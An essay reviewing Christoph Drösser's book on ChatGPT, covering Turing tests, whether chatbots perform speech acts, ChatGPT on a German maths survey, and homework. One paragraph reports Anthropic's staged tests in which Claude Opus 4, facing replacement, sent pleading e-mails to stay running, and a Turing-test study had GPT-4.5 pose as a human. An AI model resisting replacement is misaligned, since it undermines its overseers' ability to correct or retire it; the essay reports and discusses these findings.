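Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a proper Turing test in 2025. Participants chatted with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then had to pick the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, participants picked it 73 percent of the time. Without that role, they picked it 36 percent of the time. GPT-4o, a successor to the model Drösser used, got 21 percent without a role, and ELIZA got 23 percent. So Drösser had identified the main obstacle, the program's tendency to reveal that it is a program, and a suitable instruction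 was enough to remove it.

People still disagree about what such results mean. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) distinguishes those who take a pass as a sign of intelligence, those who agree that language models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and those who think the models haven't passed at all. Drösser's remarks about soulless algorithms put him closest to the second group.

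### Can a chatbot promise anything?

Drösser doesn't equate ChatGPT's language with ours because people do things with words. When a registrar pronounces a couple married, their legal status changes. The British philosopher John Austin called such utterances speech acts. Drösser adds that people don't need an official position to perform one. Someone who shouts "I'm leaving you!" in a quarrel performs a speech act too, as does someone who apologizes, admitting guilt and offering peace, though the apology only takes full effect if the other person accepts it.

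Speech acts involve intentions, and Drösser says a language model's only intention is to continue the user's text word by word. He quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, who writes that such a model isn't trying to inform, persuade, help or warn anyone. It can't make a promise, and it has no obligation to tell the truth.

Dietterich was replying to an essay by the linguist Christopher Potts. In Drösser's account, Potts agrees that current models have no intentions but thinks later ones might. Potts predicts that within 50 years a language model will beg its human operator not to switch it off, and that the plea will seem genuine to us, not like a programmed trick. Drösser, writing in what he calls year 2 after ChatGPT, prefers not to speculate about the next 50 years.

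Drösser places Potts at the University of Massachusetts, but Luohan Academy's 2023 interview *Chris Potts* introduces him as head of the linguistics department at Stanford. It also dates a blog post by Potts on whether language models can understand language to October 2020. This is probably the essay Drösser means, and if so, its "current" models are those of 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

By the time of the interview, Potts had become more confident. He saw a lot of evidence that models were learning to connect words with concepts, and thought they were "on the road to true understanding". Even so, a system might understand a sentence without wanting anything. Potts also warned that understanding would not make the models more trustworthy, just as it doesn't make people more trustworthy.

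Dietterich (2024) remained critical in *What's Wrong with Large Language Models*, a set of slides for a talk. He grants that the models can do surprising things, such as converse on a huge range of subjects and learn new tasks from a few examples. But he thinks they have so many flaws that researchers should build a new kind of large model instead of spending a lot of money working around the flaws.

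Drösser's "one intention" describes the first stage of training better than the finished chatbot. Potts points out in the Luohan Academy interview that the best models also learn from people who compare and rank their answers. This training rewards answers that people prefer, so "continuing the text" leaves out much of what shapes ChatGPT's replies. The training method alone doesn't settle whether the result counts as an intention.

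Part of Potts's prediction came true much sooner than he expected. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported on staged tests in which its model Claude Opus 4 learned that it was about to be replaced. When it had the choice, it tended to send pleading e-mails to the people in charge. Nobody had programmed the pleas, but the model's training data included many stories about machines that don't want to be switched off, so it could have been imitating them.

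Dietterich may be right that a chatbot can't promise anything, but a company that lets one talk to customers can still have to pay for what it tells them. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The linguist David Schlangen (2025) takes a similar approach. He sets aside unclear notions such as "meaning" and "understanding", and asks whether a machine's assertions work as speech acts in the way human ones do.

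Drösser also reports the argument that language models can't match us because they learn from text alone, while a child connects words with things and events in the real world. Potts rejects this kind of reasoning. He says in the interview that machines may learn differently from people, but nobody has shown him that they couldn't reach the same result.

Drösser also argues that people sometimes talk like small ChatGPTs. In small talk, for instance, someone who answers "How are you?" with "Fine, thanks" has probably completed a familiar pattern without consulting their feelings, and ChatGPT gives much the same answer. But Drösser insists that people usually have vague, unspoken thoughts that they must work to turn into a sequence of words, and that the models have no such thoughts, however perfect their texts become.

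### Better than 92 percent of Germans

Drösser writes that even the developers can study a language model only by typing in text and watching what comes out, much as a zoologist studies a new species. In fact, developers can also examine the calculations inside the model, which Potts regards as the best hope of making its behaviour predictable. A journalist can still type in text, as Drösser did with a mathematics test.

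ChatGPT did better than 92 percent of Germans on the test, a large representative survey that Drösser had helped to develop for Die Zeit. Most of the tasks were word problems, so the program had to work out the mathematical problem from a description before it could calculate. It could even read a chart of the gold price. Drösser adds that language models still made "dumb" mistakes in pure arithmetic.

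He doesn't name the test, but it is almost certainly the 2013 survey "Bürgerkompetenz Rechnen" ("citizens' competence in arithmetic"), which *So rechnet Deutschland* (Kortenkamp and Lambert, 2014) also calls the "ZEIT-Mathetest". According to Stiftung Rechnen's *Studie Bürgerkompetenz Rechnen* (2013), the polling company forsa put the questions to 1,027 people aged 18 to 65. The foundation ran the survey with Die Zeit and two universities. The foundation credits the tasks to professors Ulrich Kortenkamp and Anselm Lambert and doesn't mention Drösser, who may have contributed from the newspaper's side.

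| Task | Correct answer | People who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| Add 79 and 25 | 104 | 97% |
| A share falls by 10% and then rises by 10%. Is it worth more, less or the same? | Less | 66% |
| A bucket of paint covers 30 m². How many do you need for the walls and ceiling of a windowless cellar 5 m by 6 m and 2.5 m high? | 3 | 52% |
| In which year did gold cost 750 dollars an ounce? (chart) | 2007 | 31% |
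| How much longer do 240 km take at 100 km/h than at 120 km/h? | 24 minutes | 28% |

The cellar shows what Drösser means by a mathematical core. The walls have an area of 55 square metres and the ceiling 30, which makes 85 square metres, or 2.8 buckets. You then have to remember that shops sell only whole buckets, so the answer is three. The most common wrong answer was two.

There were 30 questions, counting sub-questions separately, and the average person answered just under 20 correctly. ChatGPT ended up in the top 8 percent, which would be about 80 of the 1,027 people. Drösser doesn't say how many answers it got right, and Stiftung Rechnen lists results only by task, so we can't work out its score from the 92 percent figure. The tasks were also about ten years old by then, and GPT-4 may have been trained on them and their answers. I therefore think the result is good evidence that ChatGPT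 could handle everyday word problems, but weaker evidence of its exact rank.

The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. In June 2026, Ruhr University Bochum (2026) reported that Christian Stump and his colleagues had tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on advanced mathematics problems. Only two problems remained completely unsolved. Drösser's remark about dumb mistakes has become outdated just as quickly, since chatbots can now use an ordinary program for long calculations.

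### Homework after ChatGPT

ChatGPT can solve word problems, so it can also do homework, and within days of its release teachers were warning of the end of homework. Drösser responds by citing Socrates, who complains in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing will make people forgetful. Critics later said that printing would flood the masses with trash and that typewriters would spoil the slow formation of thoughts. He grants that these fears always had some basis, but says that people always concluded in the end that the benefits were greater.

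He remembers a homework task from the late 1990s in which pupils had to find information about hedgehogs on the internet and print it out. They learned nothing from printing the pages and had to realize that they also needed to read them. He seems to expect something similar with chatbots.

The German "Besinnungsaufsatz", a school essay that weighs arguments for and against and then reaches a verdict, suits ChatGPT especially well because its structure is so fixed. When Drösser asks whether children should be paid for housework, ChatGPT easily produces both sides and recommends paying only for extra tasks. He finds ChatGPT a little short of opinions but considers the answer sensible. He also isn't sorry that ChatGPT has cast doubt on the American college application essay, since an industry of expensive coaches already helps applicants write it.

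He has little faith in school bans on ChatGPT because they are hard to enforce. Plagiarism software finds copied passages, but ChatGPT writes new sentences. OpenAI released a tool for detecting AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it half a year later because it was too inaccurate. A teacher who accuses a pupil therefore has little evidence.

The historical argument is weaker than it sounds. The people who judged writing to be worth some loss of memory had grown up with it, and couldn't know how good their memories would have been otherwise. And even if several earlier technologies turned out well, the next one may not. In a study of nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how chatbots affect learning. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48 percent more of the practice problems correctly, but in a later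 exam without it they scored 17 percent lower than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The study supports Drösser's optimism only if schools choose the tool carefully.

He has better support for what he says about cheating. Kortenkamp, who helped write the Die Zeit test, later discussed the subject in *Mathematische Kernkompetenzen im Angesicht von KI*. Pupils were among the first to notice that AI could spare them tedious learning, but research suggests that they don't necessarily cheat more than before. According to the paper, the harder problem is justifying why pupils should have to learn something that a machine does just as well or better.
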